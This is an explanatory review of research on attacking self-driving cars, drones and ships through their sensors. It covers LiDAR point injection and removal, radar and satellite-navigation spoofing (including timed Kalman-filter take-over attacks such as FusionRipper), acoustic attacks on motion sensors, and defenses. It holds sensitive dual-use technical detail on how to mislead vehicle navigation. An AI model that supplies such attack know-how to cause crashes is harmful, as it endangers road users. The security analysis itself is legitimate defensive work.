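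Indoors, this adaptive attack removed all the points from one fingerprinted sensor and 96% from another within a window 20 degrees wide. The 2024 method had removed at most about 20%. When the team widened the window to 60 degrees, the share removed from the more resistant sensor fell to 38%. A third sensor tolerated such large errors in the gap that the 2024 method already defeated it. Because protection varied so much between products, a buyer who reads "pulse fingerprinting" on a data sheet learns little about how well the sensor resists a laser.

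Makers could use longer codes that are harder to match by chance, but LiDAR shines into people's eyes. Twice as many pulses at full strength would double the laser power reaching an eye, and weaker pulses would shorten the sensor's range. Sato and colleagues therefore think some simplicity is unavoidable, but they urge makers to randomize as much as possible.

### The test at 60 km/h

At long range the main difficulty is aim, since an error of one degree puts the beam 1.7 metres off target at 100 metres. Earlier teams had trained a camera system to recognise the LiDAR's housing. When Sato and colleagues tried this, it worked at 5 metres and failed completely at 10. They solved the problem by detecting the infrared light that a LiDAR must emit to work. The method also works at night and on different makes of LiDAR, and a car can't hide the light without switching off the sensor.

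The team rented a private road and set up their device 2 metres from the lane. A volunteer acting as a pedestrian stood 10 metres from the device, also 2 metres outside the lane. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards the device and the volunteer, and the attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the device. The team recorded results over the last 70 metres before the volunteer. They did four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h.

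They tested attacks on two newer LiDARs. They used the 2024 method on the Livox Horizon, which isn't among the sensors they identified as using fingerprinting, and the adaptive version on the Hesai AT128, which does use it. The table gives the results at 60 km/h, along with how often the detector found the pedestrian when there was no attack.

| Distance from car to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: detected with no attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: detected with no attack |
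|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

In the Horizon test, the pedestrian stayed hidden until the car was little more than 20 metres away. Sato and colleagues take 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. If the software detects the person at exactly 20 metres and needs half a second to react, the car covers 8 metres before it starts braking, brakes over the remaining 12, and reaches the pedestrian at nearly 40 km/h. The attack succeeded at least as often at 60 km/h as at 10 km/h.

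The AT128 result is harder to interpret. At 20 to 30 metres the attack's success rate was 50%, but the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time with no laser at all. If a success simply means that the detector missed the person, the laser may have contributed nothing at that distance. The 100% rates beyond 50 metres are more convincing, because the detector always found the pedestrian at that range without the laser. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success rate at closer range mainly to sweeps in which their device failed to pick up the LiDAR's light and so didn't fire. They think better equipment would fix this.

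The attack on the Horizon needed no knowledge of its scan pattern, but for the AT128 the attacker had to know roughly when each sweep would pass over the pedestrian, and could work this out from the LiDAR's own light. Both attacks also required knowing the LiDAR's height in advance and choosing a straight, flat road, because the attacker's device turned only from side to side. The parts cost about $2,300, and the laboratory instruments and laptop that ran them cost over $10,000 more. A criminal group could afford that, but Sato and colleagues also list the engineering effort as an obstacle.

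### A vehicle that drove itself

A person drove the car in the 60 km/h test, so the detector's output did not affect how the car moved. For a second test, Sato and colleagues used a small development vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving stack. It carried an older LiDAR with a predictable scan and detected objects by grouping LiDAR points. The team placed an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV in its path. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of the dummy without the laser, but drove into it when the laser hid it from the LiDAR. The collision happened at no more than 5 km/h, a speed chosen to protect the equipment.

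The team then injected a false wall. The vehicle, travelling at up to 15 km/h, stopped in front of it and stayed there as long as the attack lasted. They also injected a wall in front of the human-driven car, which had the same type of older LiDAR and was travelling at 60 km/h. They placed about 1,000 false points on average when the wall was 20 to 30 metres away. As with traffic signs, creating a false object doesn't require as sustained an attack as hiding a real one, since a few frames of a false wall may be enough to cause hard braking.

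None of these tests combined high speed with a car driving itself. Sato and colleagues consider a high-speed crash very likely to be feasible. That inference is fair for a vehicle that depends on one LiDAR, but much weaker for a robotaxi with several LiDARs, cameras and radar. According to their conference slides, the researchers warned five LiDAR suppliers and eight autonomous-driving companies, and one car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate before publication.

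A defender can also exploit the random noise with which the removal attacks fill part of the point cloud, because it looks nothing like an empty road. Software that checks for this noise could treat the area as unknown and slow the car down, as a driver does in fog. The attacker could still delay the car but would find it harder to make the car hit someone.

### The car's position, its wiring and its radar

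A car also uses LiDAR to find its place on a map. In a step called scan matching, the software shifts and turns the latest scan until its points line up with earlier scans or stored ones. Erasing points at random does little harm, because the remaining points are still enough to determine the position. Nagata and colleagues therefore looked for places where the match depends mostly on a few points.

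A point on a long wall fixes the car's distance from the wall but not its position along it. Scan matching adds up the contributions of all the points in the matrix *H* = Σ *J*ᵢᵀ*J*ᵢ, where *J*ᵢ describes how the mismatch at point *i* changes when the car's estimated position shifts or turns. The smallest eigenvalue of *H* measures how firmly the scan fixes the position in its weakest direction. The software corrects its estimate by *H*⁻¹*b*, where *b* combines the remaining mismatches, so as that eigenvalue approaches zero, a tiny mismatch produces a very large correction. On an open road beside a long barrier, one building may be the only thing that fixes the car's position along the road, and if a laser hides it, the estimate can drift in that direction. In a street with buildings on all sides, a single laser can't hide enough of them to cause this drift.

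In real-world tests on ground vehicles, Nagata and colleagues caused position errors of at least 4.2 metres in all three localization programs they tried. By their figures, a shift of 0.29 metres is enough for a vehicle to touch the lane line on a local road. But they assumed that the vehicle follows a fixed, known route, as an autonomous bus might, and finds its position with LiDAR alone. Many vehicles also use motion sensors and satellite positioning, which should make errors of this size harder to cause. The result is most worrying for shuttles and delivery robots with simple sensors, because they tend to repeat the same route every day.

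An attacker can interfere with a LiDAR using radio waves, which bypass the lens and the filter that blocks unwanted light. Any wire can act as an aerial, so a strong transmitter can induce currents in the sensor's circuits. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Jin and colleagues, who altered the point cloud this way and could also switch the sensor off. Zhang and colleagues note that similar attacks on motion sensors require the attacker to be close and well aligned, and that shielding weakens the effect. The same limits probably apply to LiDAR.

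Car radar measures distance differently from LiDAR, but an attacker can deceive it on the same principle. The radar sends a chirp, a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily by *S* hertz per second. By the time an echo returns from distance *d*, the outgoing frequency has risen by *f* = 2*Sd*/*c*, and the radar calculates the distance from this difference. A transmitter that imitates the chirp with a chosen offset therefore makes a false object appear at a chosen distance. Attackers can also drown real echoes in noise or, with more precise control, shift the direction in which an object appears. The false signal weakens with distance, and a radar that varies its chirps unpredictably is harder to imitate. Automatic emergency braking commonly relies on radar, so spoofing could affect many ordinary cars as well as robotaxis.

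### How a ghost vehicle reaches the brakes

Zhang and colleagues devised the System Error Propagation Graph to work out when a false reading changes how a car moves. Each node is an attack, an error inside the car or a physical result such as braking. Each link between nodes has conditions that must hold for one error to lead to the next. The graph also grades each error by how precisely the attacker controls it, how strong it is, how many consecutive frames it lasts, and how close to the car it takes effect. An attack is feasible only if every condition holds along at least one path from the laser to the physical result.

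One example is a ghost vehicle, a set of false LiDAR points that the detector reports as a car. The camera shows an empty road at that spot, so the ghost survives sensor fusion only if the LiDAR's result outweighs the camera's. The shortest path from there leads directly to the planner, which brakes if the ghost is close ahead.

Fake objects close to a LiDAR are hard to create because nearby objects fill more of the sensor's view. The back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high covers about 20 by 17 degrees at 5 metres, but only about 5 by 4 degrees at 20 metres. A LiDAR with evenly spaced beams therefore records roughly 16 times as many points at the shorter distance, and the attacker has to place them over a much wider angle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that faking a convincing object within 5 metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors.

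An attacker can also exploit the car's own forecasts to make it brake, without creating a ghost close to it. Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h, or 14 metres per second, and the attacker creates a ghost 25 metres ahead in the next lane. The ghost moves forward at 2 metres per second and sideways, towards the car's lane, at 1.5. The tracker links the detections into one moving vehicle and bridges frames in which the attack fails. The prediction module extends this movement and forecasts that in two seconds the ghost will have moved 3 metres sideways, into the car's lane. At its current speed, the car would by then be only 1 metre behind the ghost. The planner therefore has to brake now, and to keep a 10-metre gap it has to slow the car by nearly 5 metres per second every second.

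On this path, the ghost has to move plausibly, and under the graph's rules prediction needs a steady error. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames doesn't count as steady by itself, although tracking may smooth it enough. Zhang and colleagues consider such a ghost achievable with existing techniques. However, a moving ghost needs synchronized pulses, and Sato and colleagues describe synchronization as virtually impossible against a LiDAR with randomized timing. For now, the attack seems feasible mainly against cars with older sensors.

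The distance at which a false obstacle triggers braking also depends on speed. At 60 km/h, a car must brake immediately for a stationary wall 25 metres ahead, and Sato and colleagues placed about 1,000 false points at that range. A fast car with an older LiDAR may therefore brake for a false obstacle even if prediction plays no part in the decision.

The graph doesn't show how likely any of this is. Two experts drew a graph for each attack and settled their differences by discussion. Then 15 researchers each checked the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs handle uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues did not test the ghost's path with a real laser. The graph is good for finding the conditions that an experiment left out.

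### Why attacks that fool a detector may not move a car

Researchers testing attacks leave out sensor fusion more often than any other condition. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or localization, and only 4 were tested on a system that combined sensors. The published success rates for the other 55 describe one sensor's contribution to a decision. Hiding a pedestrian from the LiDAR achieves little if the camera still detects the person and the car brakes when either sensor detects someone.

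The attacker also needs control that is hard to maintain outdoors, where weather, light and vibration change what the sensor receives. The attacker seldom knows the exact sensors and software in the target car, and some published attacks depend on information that no outsider would have, such as the victim car's current LiDAR image. The attacker must also sustain the error, because tracking and filtering are designed to correct brief ones. Zhang and others found in an earlier attack on trajectory prediction that sustaining an error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

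Even a persistent error may have no effect, because production-style software contains rules that a laboratory pipeline lacks. One published attack places objects around a parked car to make the victim's software predict that the car will pull out. The attack would fail against Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving stack, because Apollo doesn't predict the path of an object that is barely moving. Apollo also uses its neural network for prediction only when a vehicle is near and the lane markings are unclear. A researcher who connects a detector directly to a prediction network will therefore find a vulnerability that a car running Apollo doesn't have in most situations.

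Many errors cause harm only in certain situations. A misread sign or a delayed detection causes a crash if another vehicle is in the car's path, so the attacker has to wait for that situation or arrange it.

Later parts of the driving software can enlarge a small error as well as remove it. Zhang and colleagues showed this on recorded driving data by relabelling a nearby car as a motorcycle for half a second. The tracker dropped that car's history and started again, which briefly left it without a predicted path. Delaying the LiDAR data by one second made a fusion model miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. An error of less than a metre in the self-driving car's estimate of its own position made another vehicle appear about to accelerate towards it, because the software uses that position to place everything else. The researchers inserted these errors directly into the data, so the experiments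 show what could follow from a successful sensor attack, but not whether anyone could carry one out.

### Fusion as a defence and as a target

How well sensor fusion protects a car depends on its rule for settling disagreements between sensors. If the car brakes when either the camera or the LiDAR detects an obstacle, an attacker must fool both sensors to hide a real obstacle, but only one to make the car brake for a false one. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, it ignores most false obstacles, but an attacker can hide a real one by fooling either sensor. Real systems weigh the evidence in subtler ways but still face this trade-off. An attacker who knows which error the maker tried harder to prevent can try to cause the other.

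Systems that fuse camera and LiDAR data rely on the LiDAR for distance, and some attacks exploit this. In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues did so with what they called a frustum attack. A frustum is the widening wedge of space that corresponds to one box in the camera image. They placed false LiDAR points inside an object's frustum but at the wrong distance. Because these points lie in the same direction as the object in the camera image, the system can use the false distance even though nobody tampered with the camera.

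Other teams have deceived several sensors at once with a single object. In 2021, Cao and colleagues designed a shape that both camera and LiDAR fail to detect, and in 2024 Zhu and colleagues extended the idea to radar. Such objects require no aiming or timing, and anyone can leave one on a road. But the attacker has to make the object in advance, and a shape computed for one fusion model may not work on another.

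Khan, Islam and Hasan's April 2026 review, *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, shows that there is little of this work. Of the 48 studies reviewed, 17 cover attacks on cameras, 17 on LiDAR, 7 on radar and 7 on systems that combine sensors. Only 15 include real-world tests, and even fewer include tests in varied weather. Sixteen of the papers recommend sensor fusion as a defence, often without checking that it would stop the attack they describe. Khan and colleagues conclude that the field has wrongly assumed that redundancy makes fusion secure, and that defenders need to test whether the fusion step itself can be attacked.

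The conclusion is sound, but the review's own experiment adds little support. Khan and colleagues inserted a pedestrian into recorded camera images and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR data. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. They used no laser, and they acknowledge that sunlight, camera filters and pulse timing would make a physical attack harder. A more basic problem is that the detector may have ignored the camera image, because it was PointPillars, which they describe elsewhere in the paper as a model that works on LiDAR points. If so, the experiment shows only that realistic false points fool a LiDAR detector, which researchers already knew.

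Sato and colleagues are also doubtful about fusion. They argue that today's most automated vehicles rely heavily on LiDAR and that an attacker could use several devices against several LiDARs. They cite their own crash test, but the vehicle in it detected objects with LiDAR alone, so the test can't show how a camera would have changed the outcome. Fusion probably defeats many attacks designed for a single sensor, but nobody has tested it enough to say how well it resists an attacker who planned for it. Makers could settle much of this by testing their own cars, since they know how their fusion works, which outside researchers mostly don't.

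The two reviews and the study of the car at 60 km/h don't describe any LiDAR or radar spoofing attack on a car in ordinary service. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because all three cover research rather than accident investigations. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, and don't link any of them to an attack. An investigator who suspected an attack would need the raw LiDAR data from the seconds before the crash. If the car recorded that data and the maker kept it, a removal attack should appear in it as a patch of scattered points.

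## False satellite signals against drones, ships and cars

Interference with satellite navigation happens every day, whereas deceiving a LiDAR is still mainly a research exercise. Most of the interference comes from armed forces trying to stop drones and missiles, but it also affects airliners and merchant ships within range. A self-driving car should be harder to mislead because it compares its satellite position with data from other sensors, but it can tolerate only much smaller position errors than a ship can.

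### How a receiver works out where it is

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the time at which it sent the signal, and the receiver turns the travel time into a distance. An error of one microsecond in the receiver's cheap clock changes every distance by 300 metres. For a satellite at position **s**ᵢ the receiver measures

*ρ*ᵢ = |**x** − **s**ᵢ| + *cb*,

where **x** is the receiver's position, *b* is its clock error and *c* is the speed of light. It then solves the equations for all the satellites together.

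A one-dimensional example shows how delaying signals can change a receiver's calculated position. Suppose two transmitters, A and B, stand 10 km apart on a straight road, and a receiver between them is 4 km from A. Its clock is one microsecond fast, so it measures 4.3 km to A and 6.3 km to B. The distances should add up to 10 km, so the receiver subtracts 0.3 km from each and gets the right answer. If an attacker delays A's signal by a microsecond, the readings become 4.6 and 6.3 km. The receiver then subtracts 0.45 km from each and calculates that it is 4.15 km from A, an error of 150 metres. Delaying both signals equally would cause an error only in the receiver's clock. To change the calculated position, an attacker has to shift the signals by different amounts that fit one false position.

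Real satellite signals are easy to overpower because they are so faint. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares their strength to that of a couple of light bulbs more than 20,000 km away. A radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter one kilometre from the receiver needs only about one 400-millionth of a satellite's power to produce an equally strong signal, ignoring differences between antennas.

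Civilian satellite signals are also fairly easy to imitate. Their format is public so that anyone can build a receiver, and most carry no proof of who sent them. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites a spoofing device that cost $223. Armed forces encrypt their own signals, which nobody can forge without the key.

### Taking over a receiver gradually

A crude spoofer drowns out the real signals. The receiver loses track of the satellites, searches again and picks up the false signals. The position it reports then jumps, which can reveal the attack.

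A carry-off attack shifts a receiver's calculated position gradually, without a sudden jump. A receiver tracks each satellite by sliding a stored copy of that satellite's code until it lines up with the incoming signal, and the best alignment gives the arrival time. The attacker first sends a weak fake signal in step with the real one, so the calculated position doesn't change. The attacker then raises the power until the receiver tracks the fake signal, and slowly alters its timing. If the false position moves by half a metre per second, it is 30 metres off after a minute.

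The vehicle moves in the opposite direction to the false shift in its position. If false signals make an autopilot calculate that a ship has drifted 30 metres to the right of its course, the autopilot steers the ship 30 metres to the left, and the display then shows the ship exactly on course.

A carry-off attack starts with false signals aligned with the real ones, so the attacker has to know where the victim's antenna is and track it as it moves. The attack therefore targets one machine, while a crude spoofer sends false signals to every receiver in range.

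### A yacht, a stealth drone and a tanker

In June 2013, aerospace engineers from the University of Texas at Austin used false satellite signals to change the course of the luxury yacht *White Rose of Drachs*. Their signals gradually overpowered the real ones. The test showed that a ship will follow a false signal, but because the engineers and their equipment were on board, it did not show that an attacker could do this from another vessel. Shen and colleagues list demonstrations by other teams on smartphones, drones and Tesla cars.

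Rules in a drone's software may make it react more abruptly than a yacht. In *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View*, Xu, Han and colleagues describe an attack that makes a drone land by giving it a false position inside a no-fly zone. They also cite one that leads a vehicle to the wrong destination by continuously shifting its reported position by small amounts. These attacks don't affect indoor robots, because satellite signals don't reach them.

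In the most famous case, which is also the least certain, Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American reconnaissance drone, in the northeast of the country in December 2011. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had hijacked it, and spoofing is one possible explanation. The main difficulty is that the American armed forces encrypt their satellite signals. Spoofing would have worked only if the drone was using civilian signals, perhaps because jamming had blocked the encrypted ones, or if Iran recorded genuine signals and rebroadcast them. Both are possible in principle. The claim suggests that states want to be able to capture drones this way, but it is weak evidence that Iran did so, since a technical fault would also explain the loss and possession of the drone doesn't show how Iran got it.

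The evidence for spoofing at sea is somewhat better. In June 2017 about 20 ships in the Black Sea reported positions miles from where they were, and Todd Humphreys, a professor at the University of Texas, thought spoofing was the most likely cause. Iranian forces seized the British tanker *Stena Impero* in the Strait of Hormuz in 2019, and analysts at the shipping data firm Lloyd's List Intelligence concluded that false signals had probably led it into Iranian waters first. If they are right, the attackers targeted a particular ship for a particular purpose, which is rare among known cases.

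### Side effects of defending against drones

Most interference has no such target. According to Hunt, it became a problem for aircraft and ships after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and both sides began using large numbers of drones. Armed forces broadcast on the satellites' frequencies to disrupt drones and missiles, and receivers for many kilometres around pick it up. Armed forces also jam the radio links pilots use to control drones, and some drones now navigate by camera instead.

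When jamming leaves a bystander's receiver without a position, the receiver reports the loss, so the crew or the software can switch to another source. Spoofing makes the receiver report a wrong position as if it were a good one, and other equipment may use it. Pilots told Hunt that maps had shown their aircraft miles off route and that pull-up alarms had sounded when they were at a safe height. A jet's crew can switch off the alarm and navigate by inertial sensors and ground transmitters, but Ron Hay, who heads an international federation of pilots' associations, worries that crews are getting used to ignoring the warnings.

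GPS interference can make another emergency worse, as it did before an Azerbaijan Airlines flight crashed in Kazakhstan on Christmas Day 2024, killing 38 people. Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026) cites an investigation report which found that the pilots had lost GPS and received false terrain warnings while trying to land in fog. The interference was not the main cause of the crash, but it kept them from landing at their planned airport.

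The counts of affected flights are large and hard to compare. TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* takes its figure from a report by governments in the region to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body. The figure covers the first four months of 2025, which works out to about 1,000 flights a day over the Baltic alone. In April, interference affected 27.4% of flights there. Swedish authorities said investigators had traced the source to Russia. Yet according to Hunt, the Swiss tracking service GPSWise put the total at around 900 flights a day in 2026, and the affected areas included the Middle East and the Black Sea.

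EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that ICAO recorded 36,253 interference events in the 21 months to September 2024, while a separate working group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. The totals probably differ because some counts rely on crew reports and others on data that aircraft broadcast automatically, and because one event can affect many flights.

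Figures from a single country are safer for judging a trend. Mondo reports that Finland had 1,704 cases in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about 2,600. In June 2026, BNN's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026) described interference over Latvia as still high, with hundreds of cases.

For ships, Shen and colleagues cite an investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia from 2016 onwards. In 2026 Lloyd's List Intelligence named the Black Sea, the Sea of Azov, Russian ports on the Baltic and the Arctic Ocean, and the Red Sea near Sudan as the worst areas, and said that spoofing had become harder to detect over the past year. Analysts find much of it by examining the positions that ships broadcast to avoid collisions. But a crew can falsify its own ship's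 broadcast to hide a port call, so an impossible position doesn't always mean that the ship received false satellite signals.

These incidents show how easily false signals reach civilian receivers. They are weaker evidence of how an autonomous vehicle would cope with a careful attacker, because software can easily reject a position that jumps by miles. Someone attacking a particular car would shift its reported position gradually to avoid such jumps.

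### The margin in a lane

A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has (3.5 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.85 metres on each side. If it drifts sideways by more than that, it starts to leave the lane. Shen and colleagues assume that lanes on local roads are only 0.59 metres wider than the car. There the car runs off the road after drifting 0.895 metres sideways and is in the oncoming lane after drifting 2.405 metres.

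An ordinary satellite fix can be off by a few metres, which is too inaccurate to keep a car in its lane. Self-driving cars use expensive receivers with corrections from ground stations, which can be accurate to a few centimetres, and combine their output with inertial and LiDAR data. Researchers widely believed that combining these sources would defeat spoofing, because one false source couldn't determine the car's estimated position alone. Shen and colleagues tested that belief on the positioning software in Apollo, Baidu's driving stack. The software was accurate to 5.4 centimetres in Baidu's road tests.

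Apollo's software is a Kalman filter, a method that keeps a running estimate of the car's position and of how large the error in it may be. The inertial unit moves the estimate forward 200 times a second, and the possible error grows. LiDAR matching supplies a position five times a second and the satellite receiver once a second, and each reading pulls the estimate towards itself. In one dimension, the filter covers a fraction

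*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

of the gap between its estimate and the new reading. *P* is the expected squared error of the estimate and *R* that of the reading.

Suppose the filter's expected error is 10 centimetres and the satellite reading's is 30. Then *K* is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1. A false reading half a metre to one side moves the estimate by 5 centimetres, and five LiDAR readings pull it back before the next false reading arrives. If the filter's expected error grows to 30 centimetres, perhaps because the LiDAR is matching its map badly, *K* is 0.5 and the same false reading moves the estimate by 25 centimetres.

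The filter also discards readings that are too far from its estimate. With the usual threshold, the limit is about 1.96 × √(*P* + *R*), or 62 centimetres in the confident case above. This stops crude spoofing, but it can also remove correct readings. If the estimate and the LiDAR each have an expected error of 10 centimetres, the limit for the LiDAR is 28 centimetres. Once false satellite positions have pulled the estimate more than 28 centimetres from the true position, the filter discards the LiDAR readings as faulty. Nothing then corrects the false satellite positions, and the error can grow as fast as the attacker likes. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

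### Waiting for a weak moment

Fusion worked most of the time. For each ten-second window of a four-minute drive recorded in California, Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging false positions an attacker could send. In 76% of the windows, even the worst attack caused an error smaller than the 0.895 metres needed to run the car off the road. On simulated data with no sensor noise, the largest error was under 8 centimetres. But in 14% of the windows on the real drive, the take-over effect produced errors of more than two metres. This happened when the filter and the LiDAR were least certain.

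An attacker can't see inside the filter, but can watch the car. In the attack that Shen and colleagues named FusionRipper, another vehicle follows the target and applies a small, steady false offset. Usually nothing happens. When the car drifts noticeably within its lane, the filter is probably giving the false signal unusual weight, and the attacker then increases the offset rapidly. On the California drive, the team compared this with cruder attacks, allowing each two minutes:

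| Attack | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Random offsets | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Steady offset only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing offset from the start | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Steady, then growing when the car drifts | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Across six recorded drives, the timed attack had a success rate of at least 97% for running the car off the road and 91.3% for sending it into the oncoming lane, usually within about half a minute. These are best cases, since the team tried 180 combinations of settings on each drive and reported the most successful, which was different for each drive. When they chose the settings on some drives and tested them on another, the success rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. These lower but still very high rates are a fairer estimate of what an attacker could expect.

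The bigger doubt is whether the attack would work over the radio. Shen and colleagues fed false positions into recorded data and a simulator, because broadcasting fake satellite signals is illegal and expensive to do safely. They assumed that an attacker could steer the receiver in a moving car almost exactly as intended. When they tripled the errors they expected in this step, success on the California drive fell to 84.3% and 74.2%. This is some reassurance, but the study did not test whether an attacker could keep false signals aligned with a real car's antenna in traffic.

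The team also tried two simpler filters designed for general robotics, one of them for drones, whose normal error was more than a metre. Even random false positions pushed them past the off-road limit in over 95% of attempts. A cheap robot that needs lane-level accuracy would probably be much easier to mislead than a robotaxi.

Five years later, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Ghost Navigator* that an attacker could time the attack by the car's motion. Shen and colleagues had seen no significant effect of the inertial readings, but the newer team looked at a wider range of speeds and turns. If the filter is wrong about the car's heading by one degree, the inertial unit adds little to the sideways error at a steady speed. But if the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, about 3.5 centimetres per second squared of that appears to point sideways, which adds up to 44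 centimetres in five seconds. The filter allows for such errors by giving more weight to outside readings, including false ones. According to the project page, satellite positions count for less when the car is standing still or slowing down.

A car pulling away from a traffic light therefore gives an attacker a good opportunity that is easy to predict. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues triggered their attack when a car was accelerating or cruising, and compared it with FusionRipper on data from Baidu. Their attack ran the car off the road in 82% of attempts, compared with 59.5% for FusionRipper, and into the oncoming lane in 73.5%, compared with 45.5%. Its timing was also more regular, and unlike FusionRipper, it didn't need a vehicle behind the target.

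The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. Shen and colleagues had measured 84.3% for FusionRipper with tripled errors, far above the 59.5% it reached in the later test. The later test also added delays for the attacker's reaction time, which may explain part of the gap. The evidence that motion matters is more convincing than the exact size of the improvement.

Unlike the earlier study, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also tested a real vehicle driven by Apollo. It struck the kerb both on a straight road and in a turn. However, it was travelling at only 1 to 4 metres per second, and the false positions were again inserted directly into the data instead of being broadcast. The two studies show that the fusion software can fail badly once it receives false positions. It is still unknown whether an attacker on a public road could deliver those positions precisely enough.

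### Shaking the motion sensors

Sound can deceive an inertial unit from a distance more easily than radio can. The accelerometers and gyroscopes in drones and phones contain tiny masses on springs, and the electronics measure how far the masses move. A loud tone at a mass's natural frequency will shake it even if the drone is still. The sensor takes readings at fixed intervals, so a fast vibration can look like a slow movement. If the mass shakes 5,001 times a second and the electronics sample it 100 times a second, the readings show one slow swing per second, which the flight software will try to correct. Trippel and colleagues showed this weakness in accelerometers in 2017. Xu, Han and colleagues report that false motion data can destabilize a drone and bring it down. In 2021, Ji and colleagues used sound to disrupt a camera's stabilizer, blurring the picture until software could no longer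 recognize objects in it. These attacks work only at close range, so a drone high overhead is a poor target.

### What protects a receiver now

The most direct remedy is for satellites to sign their messages. Europe's Galileo system has done this since July 2025, free for any receiver that supports it. Each satellite sends its data with a short code computed from a secret key, and publishes the key a little later. The receiver stores the data and checks the code once the key arrives. By then it is too late for a forger to use the key, provided the receiver's clock is roughly right. Japan's regional system has signed its own messages since 2024 and also broadcasts signatures for GPS and Galileo messages. The United States planned to test a scheme for GPS in 2023, but no public update seems to have followed.

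A signature proves who wrote a message, but the receiver calculates its position from arrival times, which the signature doesn't verify. An attacker can therefore record genuine signals in one place and rebroadcast them in another. This delays all the signals by the same amount, so the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock, accepts every signature and calculates its position as the place where the attacker recorded the signals. Signatures do stop an attacker from inventing messages, which makes cheap spoofers less useful, but they don't prevent jamming.

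Antennas can help against both spoofing and jamming. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a spoofer usually sends all its imitation signals from one point near the ground. A receiver with two antennas side by side can detect this, because the difference in arrival time between the antennas varies across real satellites but is the same for all signals from a single spoofer. More elaborate antennas can also reduce their sensitivity in the direction of the interference, which works on jammers too. Such antennas exist, but Mondo lists filtering antennas among the things airlines are still waiting for, and a small drone has little room for one. Shen and colleagues warn that more advanced spoofers can evade some of these checks.

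Airlines are also waiting for the low-orbit navigation satellites that the European Union's defence commissioner has promised, according to TRT World. At 1,000 km instead of 20,000 km, the same transmitter would deliver a signal up to 400 times as strong, so a jammer would need correspondingly more power or have to come closer.

Most machines can already compare the satellite position with their own motion sensors. This catches a jump of several miles immediately, but is much weaker against a slow drift. An inertial unit with a constant error of one centimetre per second squared drifts 0.85 metres in 13 seconds. The FusionRipper attack took about half a minute on average, so such a unit couldn't be used to distinguish the attack from its own error. A unit ten times as accurate would take 41 seconds to drift that far, so it might work. Every modern car also has data on wheel speed and steering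 angle. A team from the University of Maryland and Huazhong University used such data to reconstruct a car's route to within 6.25 metres at best, which is accurate enough to detect that a car is on the wrong street but not that it is in the wrong lane.

Comparing the satellite position with the LiDAR position is more precise, unless the attacker also deceives the LiDAR, as Nagata and colleagues did. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when the two positions disagree. This check would have to run outside the filter, because the filter rejects the LiDAR readings during a take-over. A long run of rejected LiDAR readings would also be a good warning.

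Cameras that detect lane markings offer another check, and many ordinary cars already have them. In 2020 Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate its cameras, and Autoware, which is open-source driving software, didn't use it at all. Shen and colleagues recommended lane detection as the quickest fix, though worn markings and deliberate lane changes would cause false alarms. They warned 29 companies about their attack. They wrote in Synced (2021) that 17 had begun to investigate and one was working on a fix. They also advised companies to keep safety drivers in their test cars.

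Even a perfect alarm for false signals leaves the car without a position it can trust. The simplest response is to stop, but a car that doesn't know where it is may not be able to find the hard shoulder and could stop in a motorway lane.

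## Drones in the war in Ukraine: jamming and the move to on-board autonomy

Pilots steer most small drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine by radio, which the enemy can jam. Both armies have looked for ways to avoid relying on it. Some of their drones trail an optical fibre back to the pilot, and others carry software that finishes the attack if the pilot's signal disappears. The software makes jamming less effective, but it also means that nobody may be watching in the last seconds of the flight.

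### Why the radio link fails near the target

The most common strike drone in the war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small craft that hobbyists originally raced. The pilot watches live video from the drone's camera over one radio link and sends commands over another. By 2025 Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

To cut the command link, a jammer's signal has to be stronger than the pilot's when it reaches the drone. Both signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel, the same rule that helps a satellite spoofer. Ignoring differences between antennas, a jammer 250 metres from the drone needs only a 400th of the transmitting power of a pilot 5 km away, and at 50 metres it needs a 10,000th. If the jammer is near the target, the pilot therefore tends to lose control just before impact.

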